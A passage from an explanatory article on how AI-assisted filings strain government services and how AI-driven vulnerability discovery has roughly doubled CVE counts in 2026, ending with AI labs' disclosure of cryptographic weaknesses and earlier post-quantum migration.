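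The comparison with cars is also imperfect, because a buyer can't see inside the engine, but an official can often check a comment, for instance by asking for the furnace measurements. AI may make such checks easier. The argument is strongest for comments that nobody can easily verify, such as a resident's report that lorries shake the house at night. In Schmitz and colleagues' cases, German and Japanese officials had already stopped trying to sort consultation responses and dismissed them in batches, along with any real grievances they contained.

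### Raising the levees

Ilves, the former Estonian official, would rather redesign services than close them to AI filings. He told ChinaTalk that people who file with AI have legitimate needs and are responding to broken services, and he called it tragic to tell them to stop. AI had made requesting government records fun for his interviewer, Jordan Schneider, who sent the American government five requests in two weeks after sending one in the previous seven years.

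Institutions can redesign some services so that people don't have to apply. If a tax office already knows that a family qualifies for a benefit, it can pay it automatically, which leaves no refusal to appeal. Where people must still apply, a structured form prevents 4,000-page submissions, and a digital identity lets the office limit each person's claims. Forms work best for services with fixed rules. They work less well for an employment judge, who has to know what the manager said and why, or for a public consultation, which is meant to collect answers that officials didn't think of.

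Speed is the larger difficulty, since Schmitz and colleagues find that big redesigns can take years or even decades and that it is usually too late to begin one once a surge arrives. They expect governments to fall back on barriers, but so far governments have introduced AI tools of their own in 25 per cent of the cases, barriers in 17 per cent and redesigns in 15 per cent. Every redesign was small, such as a service for checking whether a case number is genuine.

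Slow or difficult application processes can also hold down public spending. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its spending plans on the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past. If AI helped everyone eligible to claim, spending would exceed those plans, and processing claims faster would only bring the cost forward. The government would then have to find the money or openly cut the benefit, a choice that tedious forms had let it avoid. Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that some governments maintain such burdens on purpose.

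### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

Software companies face a similar surge. When somebody reports a weakness that an attacker could use, an authorised body gives it a public number, known as a CVE. In February 2026 forecasters expected about 59,000 CVEs for the year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). By 13 November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI. Zero Day Clock points out that part of the long-term growth comes from a rise in the number of organisations that are allowed to issue CVEs.

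The flaws were in the software before anyone recorded them, so a doubled count doesn't mean that software has become twice as dangerous. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed stable, and they exploit those that researchers found with AI no more often than the others. In the first half of the year, 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI had been exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who counted them, thought that so far AI was more likely to help defenders than attackers.

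If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays stable while the total grows rapidly, the number of exploited flaws also grows rapidly. VulnCheck identified nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. By mid-November it had added 1,363 for the year, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). If VulnCheck counted both in the same way, the pace rose from about 80 a month to nearly 200. Attackers are also quicker. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026.

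In one example reported by Clubic, VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration. One of them lets an attacker take over the controller with a single request and no password. The first attempt to exploit the flaws came an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US vulnerability database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes in March.

Companies keep up with repairs best when they find the flaws in their own code. Google fixed 433 flaws in one July update to its Chrome browser, up from 11 in the equivalent update a year before, and its own staff had reported 401 of the 433, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws the same month, up from 309.

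Things go worse when outsiders find the flaws. By July, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search for flaws, had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had become published CVEs. By 9 November the number had reached 442, about 2 per cent of the July findings. The rest have not necessarily been neglected, since a finding may be a duplicate or a false alarm, and a developer may fix a flaw without publishing it. But somebody has to look at each one to know. The maintainer of curl, a free program for transferring data, could not impose a page limit as the tribunal judges could, and in January he stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because AI-written reports were swamping his team.

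Customers then have to install the fixes. In June the American cybersecurity agency dropped its fixed deadlines for this and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers already use and machines that anyone can reach from the internet. Those priorities are sensible, but in setting them the agency also admitted that organisations can't fix everything in time.

### A weakness and an earlier repair date

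In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the American government first, kept their methods secret and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The government wants everyone to adopt those standards sooner. Both companies had planned to take several more years to move their own systems to them, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

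The same tests that revealed the danger also led to earlier protection. The companies argue that finding a weakness early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding it too. Both companies sell the models, so they have an interest in saying this, and the secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how much time defenders have. Still, the argument seems right for a weakness that someone else would have found anyway, as long as defenders use the time.

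The replacement already exists, so the only remaining delay is in adopting it. Suppose a hostile government finds the same weaknesses in January 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic would have finished switching at least six months earlier, but a hospital that kept to a plan for January 2030 would be exposed for two years. AI can shorten part of the work by searching through old programs for every use of the vulnerable methods, and an engineer can check the results. It can do much less for equipment like the supermarket controllers, which owners will have to replace because the maker no longer sends updates.
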